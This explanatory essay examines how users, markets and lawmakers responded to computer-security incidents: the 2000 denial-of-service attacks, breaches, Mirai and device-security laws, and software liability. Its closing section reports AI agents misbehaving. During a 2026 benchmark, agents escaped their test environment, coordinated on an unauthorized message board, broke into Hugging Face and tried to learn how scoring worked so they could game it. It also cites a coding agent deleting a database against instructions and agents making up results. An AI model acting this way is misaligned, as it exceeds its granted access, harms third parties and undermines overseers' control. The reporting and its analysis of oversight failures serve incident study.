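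In polls, the public sounded alarmed. Moore's *Americans Say Internet Makes Their Lives Better* reported a Gallup poll of 596 internet users taken two weeks after the attacks. Only 9% said the attacks had affected them personally, but 47% said they were less likely to pay by card online, and 20% said they were less likely to use the internet at all. The question mentioned "hackers breaking into web sites", which had not happened, so the wording may have encouraged people to worry about their card numbers. In another poll, described in E-Commerce Times' *Hacker Attacks Dampening E-Commerce Enthusiasm*, almost 40% of online shoppers said they were less likely to buy online.

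According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026), seasonally adjusted online retail sales rose 42% in half a year, from $4.5 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $5.6 billion in the quarter of the attacks and $6.4 billion in the next. If 40% of shoppers had halved their spending after the attacks, sales that spring would have been 20% lower as a result, and without the attacks they would have grown 78% in the same half-year. This is hard to believe, so most of the people who told pollsters they would cut back probably did not cut back much.

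The series starts only one quarter before the attacks, so it cannot show whether growth had been even faster before that. The dot-com crash explains the drop in growth to about 4% in the last quarter of 2000 better than the attacks do.

### Visitors who did not come back

In *Switching Websites After a Denial of Service Attack*, Goldfarb (2003) looked for an effect on individual households in a record of every website that 2,651 of them visited between late December 1999 and the end of March 2000. The data did not show who had tried to reach a site while it was down, so Goldfarb estimated the probability from each household's earlier visits. For example, one household had made 41% of its earlier visits to Yahoo and visited two other sites during the Yahoo attack. The estimated probability that it had tried Yahoo first at least once was therefore 0.41 + (0.59 × 0.41), or about 65%.

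Goldfarb then compared how habits changed in households that had probably encountered the outage and in all other households. Six of the seven sites lost visits over the following seven weeks. In one version of the analysis, encountering the outage lowered an average household's chance of choosing Yahoo over a rival from 33.1% to 30.6%.

The reasons differed between sites. People who went to another portal during the Yahoo attack tended to keep using that same portal, which suggests they had formed a new habit. Users of the shopping sites did not tend to stay with the shop they had tried instead, so they had more likely lost some confidence in the site that failed. E\*Trade kept its customers, probably because moving a brokerage account is a nuisance.

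A loss like this barely shows up in totals. About a quarter of the households were online during the Yahoo attack. Even if all of them had tried to reach Yahoo, a drop of 2.5 percentage points among them would have lowered Yahoo's overall share by only about 0.6 points. Since the visits went to other portals, total internet use would not have fallen.

The estimates are fragile, however. In one version of the analysis, Amazon and ZDNet seemed to gain visits. Two news organizations also gave different times for the attacks, and most of the effects became statistically insignificant with the second set of times. Goldfarb attributes this to the second set generally covering longer periods, and so including households that never encountered an outage. But for Yahoo the two sets differ by only five minutes, and the estimated effect still shrank by almost 90%. Some users probably did leave, but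 the size of the loss is very uncertain.

### Staying online but doing less

People can also keep using a technology but avoid the parts that worry them. The best evidence comes from large surveys for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Rafi Goldberg's *Lack of Trust in Internet Privacy and Security* (2016) reports the results for July 2015, from more than 41,000 households with internet users. In 45% of these households, privacy or security worries had stopped someone from banking, shopping, posting on social networks or expressing controversial opinions online during the past year. In 30%, the worries had stopped at least two of these activities.

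The share fell to 33% in 2017, according to NTIA, and was 35% in 2019, according to *Nearly Three-Fourths of Online Households Continue to Have Digital Privacy and Security Concerns* (Cao, 2021). About a fifth of households reported a breach, identity theft or similar crime throughout the period, so a fall in crime cannot easily explain the change.

One possible explanation is that the 2015 interviews began shortly after the government revealed that intruders had accessed personnel records at the Office of Personnel Management, including some 21.5 million Social Security numbers. That year, 36% of online households with a federal employee reported a breach, twice the share among other households. Those with a federal employee were also more likely than others to avoid each activity on the list, but by 2017 this difference had nearly disappeared. This suggests that an incident can change the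 behavior of the people it affects, but that much of the effect wears off within about two years.

In 2017, households that had suffered a breach in the past year were still more likely to have avoided a financial transaction online (33%, compared with 22% of other households). This does not prove that breaches caused the caution, because households with many devices report more breaches and may also have more online transactions to avoid.

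The 45% figure sounds worse than it is, because a household counted if it had abandoned even one purchase in a year. Online retail sales rose 13% in the year before the survey. Sales had also grown while people reported security worries in 2005, the året of the ChoicePoint disclosure, when the research firm Gartner surveyed 5,000 American adults. *Confidence in E-Commerce Waning* reported that a third of internet users said security worries had made them buy less online, while consumer transactions were at record levels. Census figures show that online sales grew 27% in the year to that spring.

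These surveys and sales figures are compatible, because new users and existing users who buy more can easily outnumber the people who hold back. Nobody knows how much more the cautious households would have bought if they had felt safe.

### What happened to share prices

Share prices react long before a company reports losing customers, so economists have used them to estimate the damage from incidents. The usual method is an event study. Researchers first work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, then calculate the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the expected one:

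*abnormal return = R − (α + βM)*

Here *R* is the share's return that day, *M* is the market's, and *α* and *β* describe the share's normal behavior. If *α* is zero, *β* is 1.2 and the market rises 1%, the share should rise 1.2%. If the share falls 0.8%, the abnormal return is −2%. Averaging over many companies tends to cancel out unrelated news.

Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) measured how software makers' share prices moved after 147 announcements of flaws in their products between 1999 and 2004. The maker's shares fell by about 0.6% on average on the day of the announcement. The average loss in market value was $0.86 billion because many of the makers were very large. Shares fell further if the maker had no patch ready. A 0.6% fall is within the range of an ordinary day's trading, but it gave software makers some financial reason to fix flaws before researchers published them.

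Estimates of how far share prices fall after a breach differ. Vernon Richardson, Rodney Smith and Marcia Watson (2019) found an average fall of less than 0.3% across 827 disclosures. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), who used newswire headlines from 2012 to 2022 and a three-day window, found effects about as large as those in earlier studies of this kind. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) found a much larger average fall of 3.07% over seven days, but it covered only 54 incidents, all reported under the SEC's 2023 rule on material incidents, so minor breaches were missing. Results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.36 percentage points. If returns followed a normal distribution, shares in over a third of the companies would have risen.

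Outages have had weaker effects unless customers noticed them. Abhishta, Joosten and Nieuwenhuis (2018), in *Analysing The Impact Of A DDoS Attack Announcement On Victim Stock Prices*, studied five years of denial-of-service attacks and found a significant share-price loss only where the attack interrupted service to customers. Even an interruption did not always lower the share price. Kleinbard (2000), in *Yahoo! down but not out*, noted that Yahoo's shares rose half a dollar, to $354, on the day of its outage. eBay's shares had fallen from $89 to $83.25 when its site went down the previous August, for reasons unrelated to Mafiaboy.

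Most of these studies follow share prices for only a few days, so they cannot show how long a loss lasts. *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) followed shares for longer after 176 American incidents from 2022 to 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people, and found a significant and sustained loss. That is plausible for large breaches, but the effect is hard to isolate over long periods because many other events also move a company's share price. If individual shares typically beat or trail the market by 35 percentage points in a year, the average for 176 of them could be off by about 5 points by chance.

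A company's share price can fall even when its customers stay, because investors allow for fines, lawsuits and repairs. Capital One paid for all three while remaining a large and growing bank.

### Components that users did abandon

Some insecure parts of a technology have disappeared while the technology itself became more widely used. One example is ActiveX, Microsoft's system for running programs from web pages without a sandbox, which Microsoft left out of its new Edge browser in 2015. ActiveX had lasted almost twenty years after the Chaos Computer Club's demonstration, partly because companies had built internal software on it and South Korean banks relied on it.

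Java applets also fell out of use. In January 2013, after criminals began using another unpatched flaw, the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to turn off Java in their browsers. Google's Chrome stopped running applets in 2015, and Oracle, which had bought Sun, removed support for them from Java in 2018. Security was only part of the reason. Applets were slow to load, iPhones had never run them, and by then JavaScript could do most of the same work. Java itself remained one of the most widely used programming languages, mainly on servers, where it does not usually run code from strangers.

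Gartner's 2001 advice to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server had less effect than one might expect, given that the free Apache server was an obvious replacement and already ran more than half of all websites. In surveys by Netcraft, a company that counts websites, Microsoft's share was still above a quarter a year later. It fell to about a fifth by 2005, then climbed past 30% by 2007. Much of the recovery came from one company, GoDaddy, which moved millions of mostly unused web addresses to Microsoft's server in 2006. Website counts are therefore a poor guide to whether businesses took Gartner's advice.

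In all three cases, users could leave the product without giving up the web, but many still took years to do so. An incident seems most likely to drive people away from a product if a good substitute exists and switching is easy. Yahoo's visitors could switch with one click, and some did, but an administrator who had built a company's website around Microsoft's server needed months of work to switch.

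### AI agents since July 2026

Less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, consumers began signing up for their own agents. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December, it opened them to customers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

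The Muse figure rules out a general refusal to use agents, but it is weak evidence about whether the attack slowed their adoption. Muse and Dots both launched after July, so neither has an earlier figure for comparison. People who open a Muse account may also not use it regularly, and Meta can advertise Muse to the huge audience of its other apps.

Dots can send email and make purchases, but only through accounts that the user connects. A worried customer can therefore sign up without connecting a bank account, much as many households in the NTIA surveys used the internet but avoided banking online. The number of accounts people connect, and how often they let an agent spend money, would be better measures of trust than sign-ups.

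Businesses had started using agents well before the attack. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 23% of nearly 2,000 respondents said their organizations were expanding the use of agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting. Agents became far more capable between then and July 2026, so a higher figure after that date would not show that the attack had no effect. A fairer test would compare companies that read closely about the attack or depended on Hugging Face with similar companies that did neither.

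A lack of insurance could slow adoption even if managers are not afraid, because companies would have to pay for an agent's mistakes themselves. But insurers were already moving to exclude AI-related claims before the July attack. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company that found such an exclusion when it renewed its policy that autumn could not assume that the attack was the reason.

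Insurers had treated data breaches similarly. In 2014 the same standard wording gained an exclusion for breaches, and companies increasingly bought separate cyber policies instead. Specialist cover for AI failures was also on sale by 2025, including a policy that some Lloyd's of London insurers backed. If that market grows, exclusions will mostly make agents more expensive to use. Otherwise they will hurt small firms most, because those firms are the least able to pay for a serious mistake themselves.

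## Whether the responses fitted the harm

It is hard to judge whether a response to a security incident was too harsh or too weak, because the size of the harm is usually the least reliable number in the comparison. Insurers have had the same difficulty. They normally price a risk from its past losses, but for computer security they long had little data on those losses. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) quotes an executive at the insurer Chubb who said in 2010 that the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data".

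### How one answer can create a national total

Many published figures for losses to online crime are estimated by surveying a sample of people and scaling up their answers. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people in a population of 200 million, so each respondent stands for 200,000 people. If 19 respondents lost $200 each, their losses scale up to $760 million. If one more respondent claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion, which is 93% of the new total.

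Florêncio and Herley, who worked for Microsoft, showed that real surveys have this weakness. Nearly 5,000 people answered the FTC's 2006 survey on identity theft, and analysts discarded two of the answers as mistaken or inconsistent. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the survey's $15.6 billion estimate.

Survey errors in reported losses do not cancel out, because a victim can overstate a loss without limit but cannot report less than zero. Rare losses are also hard to survey. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported cases are false.

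Florêncio and Herley concluded that these surveys deserve no faith. That is fair for national totals, but a survey can still give some idea of what a typical victim loses, because one respondent can hardly change the median. The mean is much less stable. In complaints that an FBI-backed center passed to the police, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575.

The time victims spend is just as uneven. In the FTC survey, the median victim spent four hours sorting out the problem, but one in twenty spent at least 130. Kesari's estimate of the savings from breach notices is based mostly on the value of that time, so it may depend on a small number of very bad cases.

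Companies' own figures can also change a lot. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019) reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first estimated its losses from a malware infection at $255 million and later lowered the estimate to $84 million. Estimates for whole countries vary even more. In 2011 the consultancy Detica told the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. The Home Office later put the cost at £1.1 billion for 2015–16, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021). The two estimates did not count the same things, but a 25-fold gap is too large for either to show whether a response was proportionate to the harm.

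### Losses and the cost of defence

Few experts believed Detica's figure, most of which came from supposed thefts of company secrets. The Ministry of Defence asked for a better one, and Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, responded by separating three kinds of cost. Direct losses are what victims lose, including their time. Indirect losses fall on society more generally, for example when people avoid online banking. Defence costs include antivirus software, patches and police work. Their rough results per person per year were:

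| Type of crime | Amount lost or stolen | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Old frauds that have moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Defence costs much less than the amount stolen |
| Frauds that computers have transformed, such as card fraud | A few tens of dollars | Defence costs about the same; lost business costs several times more |
| New computer crimes, such as fake antivirus software | At most a couple of dollars | Defence and indirect losses cost at least ten times more |

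*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), an update by many of the same researchers, found much the same pattern, although by then about half of all property crime had moved online.

Spam was the most striking example. The network of hijacked computers behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on preventing spam. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software and only $400 million on law enforcement against cybercrime. They recommended spending less on such products and more on catching criminals.

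The researchers acknowledged that some of these numbers are little more than guesses. For example, they estimated the cost of companies' general defences at $10 billion, but thought only the order of magnitude was probably right.

Even if the estimates are accurate, high spending on defence may be justified. A town may spend more on its flood wall than it loses to floods because the wall works. A better test, also given by Anderson and colleagues, is whether an extra dollar of defence prevents at least a dollar of losses, but nobody has good figures for that. The spam example is more persuasive. Arresting one gang could have removed a large share of the problem more cheaply, but the people paying for spam filters could not choose that remedy, and the researchers complained that Russia had not cooperated enough.

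Loss figures are so rough that it makes sense to give more weight to a remedy's cost and whether it would have worked. A cheap measure that would have stopped the incident is worth having under almost any estimate of the harm.

### The incidents nobody remembers

The Morris worm and the California payroll break-in are famous partly because new rules followed them. Suppose five of 100 serious incidents lead to new rules. People who write about the origins of those rules will describe all five, and perhaps five of the other 95. Their readers would conclude that half of all serious incidents change the rules, when only 5% do.

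A fairer study would select incidents by their size before looking at what followed. Breach notification laws have made this easier, since some states publish the notices they receive.

Famous incidents also draw attention away from harm that builds up gradually. In business email compromise, a fraudster tricks a company's staff into sending money to the wrong account. Clayton reports that losses from this fraud reported to the FBI rose from $226 million in 2014 to about $1.3 billion in 2018. He estimates that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 together cost perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. The comparison is shaky, since a White House official put NotPetya's cost alone at $10 billion and the FBI's totals depend on what victims report. Still, the email fraud had no single dramatic day that could have served as a focusing event.

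### Mirai and factory passwords

Mirai was a worm that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016. Its creators ran a company that offered to protect servers for the game Minecraft, and they used Mirai to attack rival servers, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026).

A device infected with Mirai searched the internet for others that accepted remote logins, then tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. This was enough to infect nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours and about 600,000 at the peak, as Antonakakis, April and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

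One of the creators published the code, and on 21 October 2016 somebody used it to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach for parts of the day. The attacker was probably aiming at game companies and disrupted the other sites by accident.

The people who could have prevented the attack had little reason to do so. An infected camera usually kept working, so its owner might never notice. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had over 40% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. Antonakakis and colleagues blamed the lack of precautions that makers of desktop software had adopted after earlier worms. Microsoft, for example, had turned on its firewall by default twelve years earlier.

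The weakness Mirai used had been exploited before. In 2012 an anonymous researcher took over about 420,000 devices, mostly through default or empty passwords, to map the internet. That network, called Carna, did little visible damage, and no device law followed. The contrast with Mirai suggests that exposing a weakness is not enough to change the rules, and that an incident also has to disrupt something people use.

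The remedy was available too. According to Security Magazine's *California’s 'Other' Game-Changer*, the FTC had made similar recommendations about passwords in 2015. It still took years for them to become law:

| Law | Main duties on makers | Applies from | Time since the Dyn attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 327 | Reasonable security features; a unique password, or a forced change at first use, generally counts | January 2020 | 3 years 2 months |
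| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | No shared or easily guessed passwords; a contact for reporting flaws; a published minimum period for security updates | April 2024 | 7 years 6 months |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, first stage | Reports of severe incidents and of flaws that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours | September 2026 | 9 years 11 months |
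| EU Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Secure default settings, no known exploitable flaws at sale, and security updates, normally for at least five years | December 2027 | 11 years 2 months |

The California law is the narrowest. An earlier draft, available on LegiPlex, would also have required companies to tell buyers how to find out about patches. Legislators later added an independently tested security label as another way to comply, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

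The EU has also required basic protections in most internet-connected wireless devices since August 2025, under older rules on radio equipment. The US federal government has done less. Congress set standards in 2020 for devices the government buys, but a federal security label for consumer devices is voluntary.

### What the delay achieved

The later laws are broader. A unique password doesn't protect a camera from flaws in its software, and Antonakakis and colleagues called random passwords only a first step. Britain published a voluntary code in 2018, which became the basis for a European technical standard in 2020. By the time the British law took effect, makers around the world had a common set of requirements, whereas laws written in a hurry in 2016 could have left them with several conflicting sets.

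But the password rule did not need this preparation. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the British technology ministry (DSIT), surveyed manufacturers shortly before the law took effect and found that they generally considered its requirements easy to meet, except the duty to state how long updates would last. Even so, about six years after the voluntary code, only 17 of 33 manufacturers had introduced compliant passwords on all their products. The true share was probably lower, because fewer than one in ten of the manufacturers on the researchers' list took part, and some refused for fear of revealing that they did not comply.

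The delay has lasting effects because these laws apply only to new sales. If people keep devices for eight years on average and replace them at a steady rate, the British law had reached only about a third of devices in use by December 2026. If the password rule had become binding in 2018, it would have reached nearly all of them. Lawmakers should probably have banned shared passwords at once and taken longer over the rules on updates and testing.

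Nobody has shown how much the laws have reduced attacks. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted several networks of hijacked devices, including a descendant of Mirai called Aisuru. Reports of Aisuru's control servers more than doubled from their earlier level within four months, according to Censys, which scans the internet for exposed devices. These reports come from volunteers and may overstate the growth. Still, hijackers evidently have plenty of devices to use. A British or Californian law can help owners in Brazil only if manufacturers also sell the safer versions there.

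The British law allows penalties of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. But its enforcer, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, also has to deal with tumble dryers, fireworks and imported timber, according to the office's *Delivery Report 2025/26*.

### The responses compared

The ratings below are judgments, and fame influenced which cases are available to compare.

| Incident or problem | Harm | Remedy | Time taken | Fit to cause | Evidence of effect | Cost to bystanders |
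|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Probably under 3,000 machines; no files destroyed | CERT | About a month | Good for recovery, poor for prevention | Weak | Very low |
| The 414s | Dozens of break-ins; little known damage | Criminal law | 1 to 3 years | Partial; default passwords remained | Weak | High for some researchers and employees |
| Slow patching | Known flaws stayed open for months | Disclosure deadlines | 12 years, from 1988 to 2000 | Good | Fairly strong | Moderate; some attacks on unpatched users |
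| Worms of 2001–2003 | Millions of infected computers | Code reviews; firewall on by default | 3 years | Good | Fairly strong | Low |
| California payroll break-in | 265,000 people's records exposed; no proven fraud | Breach notices | 15 months | Poor for prevention, fair for warning victims | Mixed | Low |
| Capital One breach | 106 million people's data copied | Safer access to credentials in Amazon's cloud | 4 months to offer; over 4 years to become a default | Very good | Limited by slow uptake | Low |
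| Mirai | 600,000 devices; major websites disrupted | Device security laws | 3 to 11 years | Good for passwords; broader in later laws | Very little | Low to moderate; some unsold stock |

The speed of the response depended little on the size of the harm and seems to have depended more on how many people had to agree. DARPA could start CERT with a phone line and some money, while the device laws affected manufacturers worldwide. Changes to products generally fitted the cause best and placed little burden on other people, but companies often took years to make them the default.

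### Overreaction and neglect

Some responses were clear overreactions, including the charges against Aaron Swartz and Craig Neidorf and Congress's repeated broadening of the CFAA. Inflated loss figures encourage overreaction because a crime that supposedly costs billions seems to justify severe measures. Anderson and colleagues also point out that some crimes have a symbolic importance that makes the public demand action regardless of the losses.

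There is at least as much evidence of neglect. Vendors were slow to issue patches after the Morris worm, and Amazon was slow to change its defaults. Mirai used default passwords to break in, as the 414s had 33 years earlier. In July 2026, Censys still found over 500,000 machines that reported running Boa, a web server its developers had abandoned in 2005.

Neglect was probably a more common failure than overreaction. The written record probably understates it, because an overreaction usually has a named victim and leaves court records, while a company's failure to write a patch does not lead to a trial. But the people subjected to overreactions suffered much more than the typical owner of an insecure camera.

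### Whether laws against intruders displaced laws for makers

The United States passed a federal law against computer intrusion in 1984, but no state had a general security law for connected devices until California's took effect in 2020. One explanation is that punishing hackers let politicians show they were acting without requiring anything of software companies.

The best evidence for this is a clause that Congress added to the CFAA in 2001, through the USA Patriot Act, barring lawsuits under it for the negligent design of hardware or software. Two years earlier, customers had used the CFAA, a law against intruders, to sue the computer maker Toshiba over a faulty disk controller that could corrupt data, and Toshiba had agreed to a settlement worth about $2.1 billion.

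The law may also have protected makers indirectly, by discouraging researchers from finding and publishing flaws.

Makers would not necessarily have faced stricter rules if Congress had not criminalized intrusion. Britain made unauthorized access a crime in 1990 and still adopted device security rules early, as did California, which has had its own computer crime law for decades. In the 1980s, legislatures also had few agreed security standards to impose. Industry opposition and the difficulty of writing technical rules explain most of the delay in regulating makers, though the CFAA probably lengthened it somewhat by discouraging research.

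Mirai shows why a country needs both laws that punish attackers and laws that require devices to be secure. Its three creators pleaded guilty to CFAA violations and helped the FBI with later cases. By the time they pleaded guilty, other people had their code and the vulnerable devices were still online.

### Whether software makers should pay for insecure products

Software licenses usually disclaim or limit the maker's liability. In the United States, courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract. A maker can therefore leave most of the cost of a flaw to its customers, or to third parties such as the companies whose websites relied on Dyn.

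The main argument for liability is that companies otherwise have too little reason to prevent harm. Buyers cannot easily tell a secure camera from an insecure one, so they tend to choose whichever is cheaper. A legal duty would give companies a reason to take care and, unlike a detailed regulation, would not need updating for each new kind of attack.

Liability for negligence would not require perfect software. In a common formulation, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

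*B < P × L*

Suppose a unique password costs a maker 50 cents per camera, and each hijacked camera does $100 of damage to other people. The password is worth adding if attackers would otherwise hijack more than one camera in 200. If the damage is $20, the threshold is still only one in 40. Because the password is so cheap, whether it is worth adding does not depend much on the exact loss.

In harder cases, a court would have to decide whether a company should have spent another $10 million looking for a flaw that nobody had yet found, with poor estimates of both the probability of harm (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Software makers argue that even careful programmers leave some flaws, that the criminal does the harm, and that customers often ignore patches. Companies that expect lawsuits might also become more secretive about flaws, and volunteers might stop maintaining free software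 that millions of people rely on.

One compromise is to protect companies from liability if they follow recognized practices. The Biden administration proposed this in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, but it did not become law before Biden left office. Companies might then aim to pass an assessment instead of making safer products. Target had passed its payment card assessment shortly before its breach.

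The case for liability is strongest when a company skips a cheap and well-known precaution, such as replacing a shared factory password. It is much weaker when a reasonable search would have missed the flaw, or when the developer is unpaid.

European law is moving toward liability, though with a different test. A 2024 directive requires EU countries to treat software as a product under liability rules covering goods sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Free software developed outside a business is exempt. In Britain, the Law Commission is reviewing product liability and planned a public consultation for the second half of 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

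The EU directive would have done little for Mirai's main victims. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so Dyn and the companies whose websites became unreachable could not have used it to recover their lost business.

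## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents and what AI companies changed

Unlike a camera with a weak password, an AI agent can do harm without an attacker, because it chooses its own steps and can use whatever passwords and permissions its operator has provided. It may also treat text it reads, such as a stranger's email, as an instruction. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) calls agent failures "system failures" because a model's mistake has consequences only when combined with the access people have given it.

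### Incidents before July 2026

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a carefully written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak private data even if the user never clicked anything in it. Kumar and colleagues classify the Replit deletion as realized harm because somebody lost data, and the Copilot flaw as only demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

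Their registry holds 487 records from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm. Researchers usually report flaws before anyone suffers from them, so the percentage depends on how many such reports the registry includes and does not measure an agent's chance of doing harm. One security blog supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and without those records the figure would be 31%.

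The full registry also includes 92 failures that no attacker triggered, of which 87 did real harm. That proportion is high partly because harmless failures rarely become public. Still, security tests can easily miss failures that don't involve an attacker. For example, the 1,054 test cases for agents in InjecAgent are all attacks by outsiders.

AI companies had also seen their own agents misbehave. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorized access during internal use. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park. In May METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a report on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*,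 METR counted 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a test environment or making up results. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while". The July attack was different because the agents broke deep into another company's systems.

### How the attack became public

The victim, Hugging Face, gave the first public account of the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. It reported that AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were or which model they used.

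Hugging Face needed AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, and it first tried commercial models. Their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so they blocked much of the work. The company switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a model of their own ready before an attack, though it did not conclude that such filters were a mistake.

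OpenAI did not know that it was responsible either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained control of one of the company's own research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI connected these agents to the break-in on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them.

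The next day OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said at the time that they did this to steal the test's solutions.

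### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unauthorized message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

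OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were at most about 6% of the total. That small share offers only limited reassurance, because most of the others may never have found the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

The investigators also corrected the explanation of the agents' motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it, but their recorded reasoning shows they assumed the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. The attack could not have improved their scores, because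 OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent got its answer, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent the most effort on a task tended to take greater risks. In their reasoning, some agents identified the attack as unauthorized or unethical, and a few declined to take part. Others noted the problem but continued after another agent told them to.

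### How much harm the attack did

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which records about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a similar one, and some technical records of searches. They did not alter the public models or software that other companies download from Hugging Face, but they broke into accounts on four other services. OpenAI acknowledges that some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

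The attack therefore counts as realized harm, but it did much less damage than it could have. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, along with passwords for databases and code. A criminal with that access could have tampered with models that many other companies use. Adrien Carreira, one of the report's writers at Hugging Face, told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a setting that only simulated the result. Companies should not rely on agents to take this precaution.

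Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help build defenses against such attacks, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work, which was a sensible response to the problem with the filters, though it came after the attack.

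### Whether the agents or OpenAI were to blame

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some security experts objected to this description because it shifted attention away from the company. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep pointed out that people had designed the experiment, lowered its safeguards and kept it running (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly argued in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident".

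OpenAI's own findings mostly support the critics. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use.

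The estimate about monitoring benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the system after the attack. Nobody can show that ordinary precautions would have worked perfectly, but OpenAI clearly had chances to intervene earlier. Although nobody ordered the attack, OpenAI's decisions made it much more likely.

### Disclosure without a legal duty

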